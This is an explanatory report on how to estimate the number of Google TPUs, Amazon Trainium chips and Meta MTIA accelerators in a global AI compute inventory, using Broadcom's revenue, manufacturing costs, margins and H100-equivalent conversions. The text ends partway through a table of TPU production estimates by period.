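# Counting in-house AI chips: Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and Meta MTIA in a global compute inventory

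## In-house AI chips and the records they leave

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of multiplications at once, whereas a general-purpose processor does only a few. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026), each matrix unit in Google's Ironwood chip has 256 by 256 cells and performs 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) usually sit right beside the processor die, the piece of silicon that does this work, to supply numbers as fast as the die can use them. Developers use accelerators to train AI models and then for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests.

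Nvidia dominates the trade in accelerators. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) are merchant chips, which any cloud company, university or reseller can buy if export rules permit. An in-house chip is an accelerator that a cloud or internet company designs mainly for its own data centres. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all hyperscalers (companies that run data centres at the largest scale), design such chips largely to cut costs. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, Nvidia keeps about 75% of a GPU's selling price after production costs. A company that designs its own chips can avoid much of that mark-up. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that one Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000, while Nvidia's H100, roughly one and a half times as fast on paper, sells for more than $20,000.

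Researchers who study AI progress want to know how many of these chips exist because training and running AI models both depend on computing power. Officials who write export controls need a world total to judge how much a shipment abroad would add, and proposals to limit or pause AI computing depend on someone being able to count the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 at peak 8-bit speed. Google's share of the total is based on estimates.

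### The chip families and their makers

Google designed its first Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) more than a decade ago, for voice recognition and translation. TPUs now train and run its Gemini models and are used by nearly 100 outside customers, according to Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Ironwood, the seventh generation, became generally available to cloud customers in April 2026. Google's long-standing design partner is the American chip firm Broadcom. A design partner turns a hyperscaler's design into a chip that a factory can make, and often orders its production. For the eighth generation, Google split the line into a training chip, TPU 8t, and an inference chip, TPU 8i. Press reports name Broadcom as the design partner for TPU 8t and MediaTek of Taiwan for TPU 8i, though heise online's *Google introduces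 two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) treats both roles as unconfirmed.

Sources disagree about when Google's eighth-generation TPUs arrive. The Next Web gave late 2027, while heise online gave later in 2026. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon". That label refers to customer access. Production may have started well before that, since Epoch AI reports that production of earlier TPUs began before or around the time Google offered a preview.

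Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design house that Amazon bought in 2015, with Marvell and Alchip as outside design partners. Inferentia is the older inference line. Trainium began as a training chip but now also handles inference. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, opened the third generation of Trainium to all customers in December 2025. A year later, AWS put a companion system, Trainium3SR, into limited preview. Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the system pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its memory on the die and generates the answer word by word. Hardwareluxx (2026) notes in *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* that this second chip has no HBM, and expects the first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027.

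Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) runs mostly inference for Facebook and Instagram. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. In March 2026, with the MTIA 100 and 200 already in service, Meta announced four more generations for deployment through 2027. Broadcom is the design partner. Microsoft's Maia, which Marvell has worked on, reached its second generation in January 2026 with Maia 200, a chip for running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Maia 100 reportedly never ran production AI services at scale, so the announcement of a chip doesn't prove that a large fleet exists.

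Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95% of this co-design business, according to Tom's Hardware. An outsider therefore has only a few companies' accounts to read, including those of MediaTek, which also has a part in the TPU.

### One TPU from drawing to data centre

Google's engineers design the Ironwood chip, including its number of matrix units, amount of memory and chip-to-chip links. Google also plans how many to order. Outsiders could learn much of what they need for a chip count from that plan, but Google keeps it private. It does publish specifications, which for Ironwood include 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 192 gigabytes of memory. Announcement dates also give a rough indication of when production began. SemiAnalysis observed that Google had started announcing TPUs as they ramp into production, and Epoch AI believes that an earlier chip, the v5e, was in volume production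 several months before its preview in August 2023.

Broadcom then does the physical design, which determines where the transistors and wiring go on the silicon. It also manages supply and places the manufacturing orders, so Google in effect buys its TPUs from Broadcom. Each purchase leaves an order and an invoice at both companies. Broadcom publishes a quarterly figure for AI semiconductors that combines these sales with sales to other customers and sales of networking products. Google reports the spending only as part of its capital expenditure, which totaled $91.4 billion in 2025 and also includes buildings, power equipment and Nvidia GPUs.

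The orders go to Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to others' designs). TSMC prints Ironwood's dies on silicon wafers with one of its 3-nanometre processes. Some dies are faulty, so the number of chips a wafer gives depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC knows the number of wafers and the yield for each product. Outsiders can see TSMC's total revenue and get wafer prices and die sizes from the press and analysts, but Epoch AI has to assume the yield.

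Memory makers supply the HBM, and their contracts and delivery notes record how much went to each customer. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS to package the memory and processor dies close together, with very dense wiring between them. Because chips of this class queue for the same packaging lines, one can infer a good deal about a customer's output from its bookings there. A May 2026 survey by Tom's Hardware lists estimated bookings of about 595,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia, 150,000 for Broadcom and 105,000 for AMD, another merchant seller. Broadcom's wafers carry chips for Meta and others as well as Google, so even an exact figure for Broadcom would not give the number of TPUs.

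Assemblers then mount the package on a circuit board, add power delivery and test the module. Their work orders and test logs would let someone count the chips individually, but these records are not public. The modules go into racks with host processors, cooling and network cables. Google can link 9,216 Ironwood chips into a single "superpod".

Anthropic, the AI developer, is to receive 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks from Broadcom, worth an estimated $10 billion according to The Next Web, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for the bare module. Dividing the order's value by the module price would therefore give about 830,000 chips instead of 400,000.

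Google distinguishes a chip from a system, meaning the computing, networking and storage around the chip. Its latest products show why an inventory should do the same. The TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t with a different host processor. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, so a delivery note for a thousand 8i Max packages would represent two thousand 8i chips.

Carriers take the racks to a data centre, with customs papers if they cross a border, and technicians install them and switch them on. Google's asset register then records the number of chips at each site, and the local utility knows the power draw. Outsiders can look at satellite images and building permits, or wait for the company to make a public statement. Because chips take time to go from the factory into operation, Epoch AI cautions that its TPU figures count chips made, which may not all be running yet.

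| Step | Record | Who holds it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design files, order plans | Google | Specifications, announcement dates |
| Physical design and ordering | Purchase orders, invoices | Google, Broadcom | Broadcom's AI revenue for all customers together; Google's total capital expenditure |
| Wafer production | Wafer counts, yields, invoices | TSMC, Broadcom | TSMC's total revenue; analysts' wafer prices |
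| Memory supply | Contracts, delivery notes | Memory makers and their buyers | Press and analyst reports of prices per gigabyte |
| CoWoS packaging | Capacity bookings, output counts | TSMC, Broadcom | Estimates of total capacity and of each customer's share |
| Board assembly and test | Work orders, test logs | Assemblers, Broadcom | Nothing for a single chip type |
| Rack assembly and shipping | Build sheets, delivery notes, customs papers | Assemblers, carriers, customs offices | Occasional press reports of large orders; trade totals by class of goods |
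| Data centre | Asset register, installation records, power bills | Google, utilities | Satellite images, permits, company statements |

### What an open market makes public

Nvidia keeps its factory records private too, but its sales to other companies reveal some figures. It reports data-centre revenue each quarter, split into computing and networking. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Chip prices become public because many companies buy the chips and others, such as Dell and Supermicro, resell them in servers. Epoch AI gathered H100 prices from CNBC, the *Financial Times* and SemiAnalysis, most of them between $20,000 and $40,000. It also found a report that Apple bought racks of a newer model at $3.7 million to $4 million for 72 GPUs.

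Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given shipment figures. He said that through October 2025, excluding China, the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. His figure for the next generation, Blackwell, was 6 million, but it counted the two dies in each GPU separately, so it represents 3 million GPUs.

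Epoch AI could compare these numbers with its own model, which estimates chip volumes by dividing revenue by price. The model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which was slightly too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was about 15% too low. Epoch AI lists several possible causes for the Blackwell gap without settling on one. A 15% error is modest for this kind of work, but the model had good revenue data and plenty of price reports to draw on. More important, the error could be measured. Google does not disclose TPU volumes, so an estimate of them cannot be checked in this way.

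In-house chips have no list price. Google advertises a rental price of $2.70 an hour on demand for a TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, but that also has to cover electricity, the building and Google's profit, so it is weak evidence of what Google paid Broadcom. The two companies negotiate their price in private. Because there are no other buyers or resellers, a journalist who hears a figure from one source has few others to check it against.

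Company accounts don't list in-house chips as a separate product line. Amazon (2026) reported $46.0 billion of AWS sales for the third quarter of 2026 as one segment, which includes rented Trainium capacity along with storage, databases and Nvidia GPUs. Even a separate figure for Trainium rentals would be hard to convert into a chip count, because AWS can rent out the same chip year after year. A TPU that Google uses to rank search results brings in no chip revenue.

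Companies are beginning to sell their in-house chips as merchant chips. Vahdat lists installation in customers' own data centres as the most recent use of TPUs, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's management named sales of TPU systems among the reasons for its cloud division's growth. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers too. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Annapurna already has its own profit-and-loss account outside AWS. Chief executive Andy Jassy has told investors to expect outside sales at the end of 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

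For now, external sales are of little help in counting these chips. Google includes its system sales in a cloud segment with $30.7 billion in quarterly revenue, and Amazon has yet to start selling its systems. If either company one day reports chip sales separately, outsiders will have a direct figure for the chips it sells, but still none for those it keeps.

### Three families of evidence

Without a direct figure, estimators work from the places along the chain where something does become public.

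Most TPU estimates start from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's design partner. The estimator works out how much of that revenue came from Google and divides it by a price per chip. Nobody publishes that price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and board (the bill of materials), then adds Broadcom's margin. The result counts chips that Broadcom has sold. The method suits Google better than Amazon, which does more of the work itself. Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU, so their accounts are less useful for estimating chip numbers.

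Component orders come earlier in the supply chain. An estimator who knows how many CoWoS wafers a customer has booked, and how many packages fit on each, can calculate an upper limit on its chips. HBM purchases can be used in a similar way. These figures can run ahead of deliveries, and analysts often publish them as forecasts. For example, MediaTek has reportedly asked TSMC for seven times its previous CoWoS capacity to fill Google's orders. That suggests a steep rise in inference TPUs, but an estimator would need to know the previous capacity to calculate how many. HBM purchases also now leave out the decoding chip in Amazon's Trainium3SR, which uses no HBM.

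Deployment statements come from the hyperscalers and require no assumptions about price or yield. In February 2026, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. This is the most exact public number for any in-house chip family in this group, but Epoch AI had to ask whether "landed" meant delivered or running.

Other statements are less precise. At the company's re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said it was installing an AI chip every 14 seconds, which Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, converts to more than 6,000 a day and over 2 million a year. Garman did not say how many of these were Trainium chips and how many were Nvidia GPUs. AWS also plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. At an even pace, that would be a million a year, close to half of the annual total.

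## Choosing what to count

Garman's figure does not count Trainium separately. Even if it did, it would not specify what one "chip" is, whether chips that AWS has since scrapped still count, or whether installed chips are already running. Two estimators who agree on every fact can still produce counts that differ by a factor of two if they treat these points differently, so an inventory has to decide how to treat them before it records any number.

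### Dies, packages and racks

Makers usually publish specifications for the package, which may hold more than one processor die. The 6 million Blackwell GPUs on Huang's slide were 3 million packages, because he counted each package as two GPUs, according to the small print. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's 72-GPU rack would hold 144 GPUs by the same convention. Multiplying the 6 million by the performance of a whole package would overstate the computing power Nvidia had shipped by a factor of two.

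In-house chips can be miscounted in the same way. An Ironwood package contains two chiplets, dies that work together but have separate memory. According to Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, programming libraries such as JAX treat each chiplet as a device, so they list eight devices for a virtual machine with four chips. Trainium3 has eight cores, which customers can group into larger "logical" cores, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Getting a chip count from either cloud's software logs therefore requires knowing how the software divides each chip.

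Counts of racks or pods need the same care. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a 9,600-chip TPU 8t superpod has 300 racks, or 32 chips per rack. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a TPU 8i pod of 36 groups, each with eight boards of four chips. That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. The rest are probably spares. Multiplying the number of TPU 8i pods by 1,152 gives an estimate of how many chips Google bought, and multiplying by 1,024 gives an estimate of how many can work at one time.

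AWS advertises its Trainium3 UltraServer, a system of up to 144 chips, as up to 4.4 times as fast as the Trainium2 version. Each chip's 8-bit peak is about 1.9 times that of Trainium2, and the rest of the gain comes from putting more chips in the system. Applying the 4.4 figure to a chip count would therefore overstate the per-chip improvement by more than a factor of two.

### Flow, stock and stage

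A flow is the number of chips added in a period, and a stock is the number that have accumulated by a date. Epoch AI's rough timeline for Trainium2 shows a flow of about 300,000 chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, which gives a stock of about 1.4 million at the end of 2025. Mistaking that stock for the 2025 flow would overstate the number of chips Amazon added that year by more than a quarter.

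An estimate of the stock also depends on whether the estimator subtracts retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the documentation for its database, does not subtract them, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly matter. The resulting error is small while sales grow this fast, but it will increase if growth slows. If output doubles every year and each chip serves four years, retired chips are about 6% of all those ever made, and a smaller share of the computing power because older chips are less powerful. If output had instead stayed level for eight years, half the chips would be retired.

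An inventory can also count chips when they are made, delivered, installed or running. The 2025 annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, so a perfect count of its production would have overstated its sales by about 9%. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but its evidence for TPUs comes from the manufacturing stage.

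Amazon's word "landed" fits none of these stages exactly. The company also called Trainium2 "fully subscribed", meaning customers had taken all its capacity, and Epoch AI reads this as a hint that the chips were running. If so, more than 1.4 million had been delivered, because some chips would have been waiting for installation. But Amazon made the statement on 5 February 2026, so the figure probably includes five weeks of deliveries from 2026 and is too high for the end of 2025. These errors would at least partly offset each other, and Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its year-end estimate, with an error of perhaps 10% either way.

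An inventory should list projected shipments separately and leave them out of its count of existing chips, because they are only plans. For example, The Next Web reports that Google projects 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026 and more than 35 million in 2028.

### Lining up the dates

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025 and Broadcom's on 2 November 2025, so their "2025" sales figures cover years that ended more than nine months apart.

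To convert Broadcom's quarters to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Suppose Broadcom shipped 300,000 TPUs in the 91 days to 2 November 2025 and 450,000 in the next 91 days (both numbers are invented). The calendar quarter from October to December contains 33 days of the earlier period and 59 of the later one:

300,000 × 33/91 + 450,000 × 59/91 ≈ 401,000

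Treating Broadcom's fiscal fourth quarter as the calendar fourth quarter would have given 300,000, which is 25% too low. Assuming a constant rate within each quarter causes a smaller error, because shipments usually grow during the quarter.

Counts based on components need a further shift in dates. If parts go into production eight to ten weeks before the finished chip ships, memory used in October counts toward chips shipped in December or early January.

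### Converting to H100 equivalents

Adding up chips of different generations says little about computing power. A million TPU v5e chips have about one-twelfth of the 8-bit capacity of a million Ironwoods. Estimators therefore convert to a common unit, most often the H100 equivalent:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

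The H100's figure is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. "Dense" excludes the higher peaks that some chips reach only when they can skip zeros in the data. For 16-bit arithmetic on Trainium3, for example, AWS gives a dense peak of 671 trillion operations per second and a sparse peak of 2,517 trillion. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that developers now use them widely for inference and that the major laboratories also use them for training.

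Trainium2's peak dense 8-bit throughput is 1,299 trillion operations per second, so about 1.5 of the chips make one H100 equivalent. Amazon's 1.4 million chips are therefore about 0.93 million H100 equivalents.

An 8-bit peak can be for INT8, which stores whole numbers, or FP8, which stores floating-point numbers, and some chips run one much faster than the other. Google Cloud's page for the TPU v6e gives an INT8 peak of 1,836 trillion operations per second. Its Ironwood page lists the v6e's FP8 peak as 918 trillion, the same as the 16-bit peak, probably because the v6e has no faster circuits for FP8. A million v6e chips are therefore equivalent to 930,000 H100s by INT8 or 460,000 by FP8. Epoch AI uses the highest 8-bit figure for each chip, which for the v6e is twice the peak available to a developer working in FP8.

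For the eighth generation, Google's technical account gives only 4-bit peaks, 12,600 trillion operations per second for the TPU 8t and 10,100 trillion for the 8i. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 4-bit format doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, so its 8-bit peak is probably about 6,300 trillion. For the 8i, heise online reports 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations per second for a pod of 1,152 chips, or about 10,100 trillion per chip, which matches Google's 4-bit figure. Either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed or one of the figures is mislabeled. SemiAnalysis describes the 8i as having native 4-bit support, which normally means that 4-bit work runs faster, so the more cautious assumption is that its 8-bit peak is half its 4-bit peak. That makes each 8i worth about 2.6 H100s, or 5.1 if heise online's label is right.

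The table gives peak throughput in trillions of dense operations per second. Most figures come from Google's and AWS's documentation, including Google Cloud's *TPU v5e*. The v5p's INT8 figure comes from StorageReview.

| Chip | 8-bit peak | 16-bit peak | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | H100 equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 393 (INT8) | 197 | 16 | 800 | 0.20 |
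| TPU v5p | 918 (INT8), 459 (FP8) | 459 | 95 | 2,765 | 0.46 or 0.23 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 (INT8), 918 (FP8) | 918 | 32 | 1,638 | 0.93 or 0.46 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 (FP8) | 2,307 | 192 | 7,380 | 2.3 |
| TPU 8t | about 6,300, if half the 4-bit peak | – | 216 | 6,528 | about 3.2 |
| TPU 8i | about 5,050, if half the 4-bit peak | – | 288 | 8,601 | about 2.6 |
| Trainium2 | 1,299 (FP8) | 667 | 96 | 2,900 | 0.66 |
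| Trainium3 | 2,517 (FP8) | 671 | 144 | 4,900 | 1.3 |

Meta's chips are harder to convert to H100 equivalents. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, most of them probably the older MTIA 100 and 200. Epoch AI describes both models as equivalent to a small fraction of an H100. If the fraction were one-tenth, half a million of these chips would add only 50,000 H100 equivalents.

### Where peak figures mislead

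The ranking of the chips depends on which specification is counted. Trainium3 has a 37% higher 8-bit peak than the TPU v6e, but the v6e has a 37% higher 16-bit peak. Trainium3 also has nearly double the 8-bit peak of Trainium2 but almost the same 16-bit peak. Replacing each Trainium2 in a fleet with a Trainium3 would therefore nearly double its H100 equivalents, if these are based on 8-bit peak, with almost no gain for a customer who trains in 16 bits. The TPU 8t has more memory than Ironwood but 11.5% less memory bandwidth.

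Bandwidth matters most when a model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or piece of a word. For a 28-gigabyte model serving a single user, each reading takes at least 17 milliseconds (28 ÷ 1,638 seconds) on the v6e and 10 on the v5p. The v5p is faster even though its INT8 peak is only half as high. Serving many users at once spreads each reading over more answers, so arithmetic speed matters more. Epoch AI therefore considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

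Measured performance also depends on software and number format. Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 have nearly the same 8-bit peak, but when SemiAnalysis ran models on both at FP8, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar in one type of serving. Part of that gap reflects price, so it can't be used to convert one chip's computing power into the other's. Nvidia stayed ahead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood has no circuits for, but the quality of the answers dropped somewhat.

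Comparisons across number formats cause the largest errors. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation, Ironwood. According to ServeTheHome, the 8t figure is 121 quintillion 4-bit operations per second, while Ironwood's 42.5 quintillion are 8-bit operations. The ratio is fair for 4-bit work, since xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Ironwood runs 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. If the 8t's peak halves at 8 bits, the pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's.

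The Next Web reported that an Ironwood superpod has more than 24 times the capacity of the El Capitan supercomputer. But engineers rate supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic, which takes far more work per operation, and Data Center Dynamics explains that equal scores in 64-bit and lower-precision arithmetic do not mean equal computing power.

### One entry in the inventory

An inventory should record the number of chips of each generation and calculate H100 equivalents afterwards. If Google publishes the peak 8-bit throughput of the TPU 8i, anyone can correct the total without repeating the count.

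Each entry needs seven fields. Stocks have a single date, and flows have a start and end date. The source grade describes only where the number came from. Grade A is a company's own number for the chip family, B is an estimate derived from published figures by a method others can repeat, C is an analyst's or journalist's number without a published method, and D is a forecast.

| Field | Trainium2 | MTIA |
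|---|---|---|
| Family | Trainium | MTIA |
| Generation | Trainium2 | Mixed, probably mostly MTIA 100 and 200 |
| Unit | Package | Chip |
| Stage | "Landed": delivered, probably running | Deployed |
| Date | 5 February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Range | 1.4 to 1.5 million | 200,000 to 1 million |
| Source grade | A | A |

Both entries have the top grade, but the top of the MTIA range is five times the bottom because Meta said only "hundreds of thousands". The Trainium2 range is narrow only for the day of Amazon's statement. With Epoch AI's 10% allowance, the range for 31 December 2025 would be about 1.26 to 1.54 million.

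## Estimating TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue

An estimator who wants a TPU entry for the inventory can follow Epoch AI's calculation from Broadcom's revenue, most of which Epoch AI describes in enough detail to repeat. The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database amounts to this formula:

TPUs = AI revenue × XPU share × Google's share ÷ average price per chip

Broadcom uses the term XPU for the custom accelerators it supplies, including TPUs. Its executives say roughly how much of its AI revenue comes from XPUs, but outsiders have to estimate Google's share of that revenue and the average price per TPU. The average price depends on what each TPU generation costs to make, how much margin Broadcom adds, and how many chips of each generation it delivered in the period.

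### Google's spending with Broadcom

Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion. Executives told investors that XPUs made up roughly 65–70% of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The rest came from networking products, which move data between accelerators. Google and Meta were the two main XPU customers. Epoch AI subtracted the roughly $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom and attributed the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. If a smaller customer that Epoch AI left out had bought $300 million of XPUs, the estimate of Google's spending would be about 4% lower.

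Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. The company said XPUs made up 65% of its AI revenue in the third quarter, and applying that share to the whole year gives about $13 billion in XPU revenue.

Epoch AI estimates Google's part of the $13 billion in three ways. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75% between 2024 and 2025, and if its spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate, that spending reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Some estimates put Google at about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, which implies roughly $12 billion. HSBC expected Google's share to be 78% in 2026, when Broadcom would be supplying more customers, so a share of 85% or more in 2025 is plausible. Other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion.

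These estimates agree on about $12 billion, but they are not three independent measurements. Capital expenditure also covers buildings and Nvidia GPUs, so it could rise by 75% while TPU spending rose much faster or slower. The analysts all listen to the same Broadcom earnings calls. The top of the range is also hard to believe, because $13 billion for Google would leave nothing for Meta, which had spent about $1 billion the year before.

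### What a TPU costs to make

For each TPU generation, Epoch AI adds up the costs of the processor die, memory, packaging and auxiliary parts. Its fuller published breakdown for Nvidia's B200 shows how each part of such an estimate works.

A foundry charges by the wafer, so each working die costs the wafer price divided by the number of working dies per wafer. The B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. About 62 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, by a standard geometric approximation. At 60% yield, 37 of them work, so each costs about $460 and the pair about $920. At 40% yield, the pair would cost about $1,370.

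Newer TPUs use more expensive wafers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip components puts a 5-nanometre wafer at about $17,500 and a 3-nanometre wafer at $19,000 to $20,000. The v6e comes from the 5-nanometre family and Ironwood (v7) from the 3-nanometre family.

At $15 per gigabyte, the B200's 192 gigabytes of HBM cost $2,880. In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI puts the dies at less than 15% of the chip's production cost. Ironwood also has 192 gigabytes, so if Broadcom pays the same price, memory makes up more than half of Ironwood's estimated cost of $4,600 to $5,500.

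Memory also accounts for most of the cost difference between TPU generations. The v6e's 32 gigabytes would cost $480 at the same price per gigabyte, which is $2,400 less than Ironwood's memory. The two chips' total costs differ by about $3,300.

Comparing the v5p and v6e gives a rough check of Epoch AI's cost estimates. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that the two chips use the same manufacturing process and a similar area of silicon, so their costs should differ mainly because of memory. The v5p has 63 gigabytes more HBM, which adds $630 to $1,260 at Epoch AI's general HBM price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Epoch AI's estimates for the two chips differ by about $850, which is within that range.

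Estimators can calculate packaging cost from the price of a CoWoS wafer or from TSMC's revenue. In its component model, Epoch AI uses $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S, the version that TPUs use. If, for illustration, 25 packages fit on a wafer and 97% pass their tests, each working package costs about $495. For the B200, Epoch AI took TSMC's packaging revenue, estimated Nvidia's share and divided it by the number of chips, which gave about $1,100 each. The TPU estimates also draw on TSMC's packaging revenue and on reports of how it divides its capacity.

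A failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it, so their cost has to be divided by the packaging yield. With $3,800 of dies and memory in each package, a yield of 95% adds $200 to the cost of every good chip, and 65% adds about $2,050. Those are the ends of Epoch AI's range for the B200, which uses a newer packaging process. CoWoS-S yields are 95–99%, so failed packages add much less to the cost of TPUs.

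The auxiliary costs are for the power delivery hardware, the circuit board, and assembling and testing the module. They total roughly $250 for a v5e.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each generation.

| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| TPU v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
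| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

None of these figures includes networking. Broadcom counts networking separately from XPU revenue, so adding it to the price of each chip would make the estimated count too low.

HBM prices are becoming the most important cost to estimate accurately. Across the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Memory contracts are private and vary with order size. If Broadcom paid $20 per gigabyte instead of $15, an Ironwood would cost $960 more to make. With a 60% margin on the extra cost, its price would rise from $12,000 to $14,400, and the same revenue would represent 17% fewer chips.

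### Broadcom's margin

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production cost:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,286 at 65%. If Broadcom earned the same revenue in both cases, it would have sold 30% fewer chips at the higher margin. Because the price depends so much on the margin, Epoch AI's price ranges are much wider than its cost ranges. Its cost estimate for Ironwood varies by about 20% from bottom to top, and its price estimate by 50%.

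Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at 50–65% for recent years and considers a figure of about 60% likely. Broadcom does not publish a margin for TPUs, so the evidence comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. In early 2024, chief executive Hock Tan said that custom chips "can command margins similar to our corporate gross margin", which was then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly said that margins on its custom AI chips (XPUs) were below those of the whole company. It also hinted that they were below those of its semiconductor division, which were in the mid to high 60s. Analysts at UBS estimated 55%.

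On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that XPU margins were 45–50%. He said that yields and costs had improved and that margins in Broadcom's AI business would be "fairly consistent" with those in its other semiconductors. The semiconductor division's margin was 68% that quarter, and Epoch AI interprets the remark as suggesting 60–65% for XPUs.

The 2025 remarks are the most useful, because they set an upper limit and Broadcom had little reason to make its margins sound lower than they were. Tan's 2026 answer is weaker evidence, because he was defending the company against a suggestion that would worry investors and was describing the whole AI business, including networking. All of the remarks also cover several customers, and Google, the largest and oldest, may have negotiated better terms.

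Reported prices offer a partial check on Epoch AI's medians. One semiconductor research firm gave prices close to those medians for the v5e ($3,000), v5p ($6,000) and v6e ($4,000), but put the v7 at only $8,000. Another analyst estimated $13,000 for the v7, and *The Information* reported $12,000. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026) gives UBS's range for the average TPU price as $10,500 to $15,000.

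The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If an Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, a price of $8,000 leaves Broadcom a margin of only 31–43%, less than the figure Tan rejected. For Broadcom to earn 55% at that price, the chip would have to cost $3,600 to make, and its memory alone probably costs about $2,900. The low price could still be right if Google pays for the memory separately or received a large discount, but $12,000 fits what Broadcom has said about its margins much better.

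### Production mix

The same revenue represents different numbers of chips depending on the generation. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5e chips but 83,000 Ironwoods. Epoch AI therefore estimates each generation's share of production in each quarter and uses these shares to calculate an average price.

Nvidia usually makes an old and a new GPU side by side for several quarters, but Epoch AI understands that TPU production switches over much faster. When v6e production started in late 2024, it replaced the v5e with little overlap. The larger training chips follow the same pattern, with v7 replacing v5p, and are made alongside the smaller inference chips.

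Google's announcements help date these changes, but they do not include quantities. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts to estimate the shares, and it warns that the actual mix could differ substantially.

The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates from January 2026, taken from the data behind Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. All figures are in thousands, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding. The first and last periods are incomplete because they follow Broadcom's fiscal calendar.

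| Period | v4i and v4 | v5e | v5p | v6e | v7 | All TPUs | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October to 31 December 2022 | 87 | 16 | – | – | – | 103 | 14 |
| 2023 | 206 | 796 | 15 | – | – | 1,016 | 193 |
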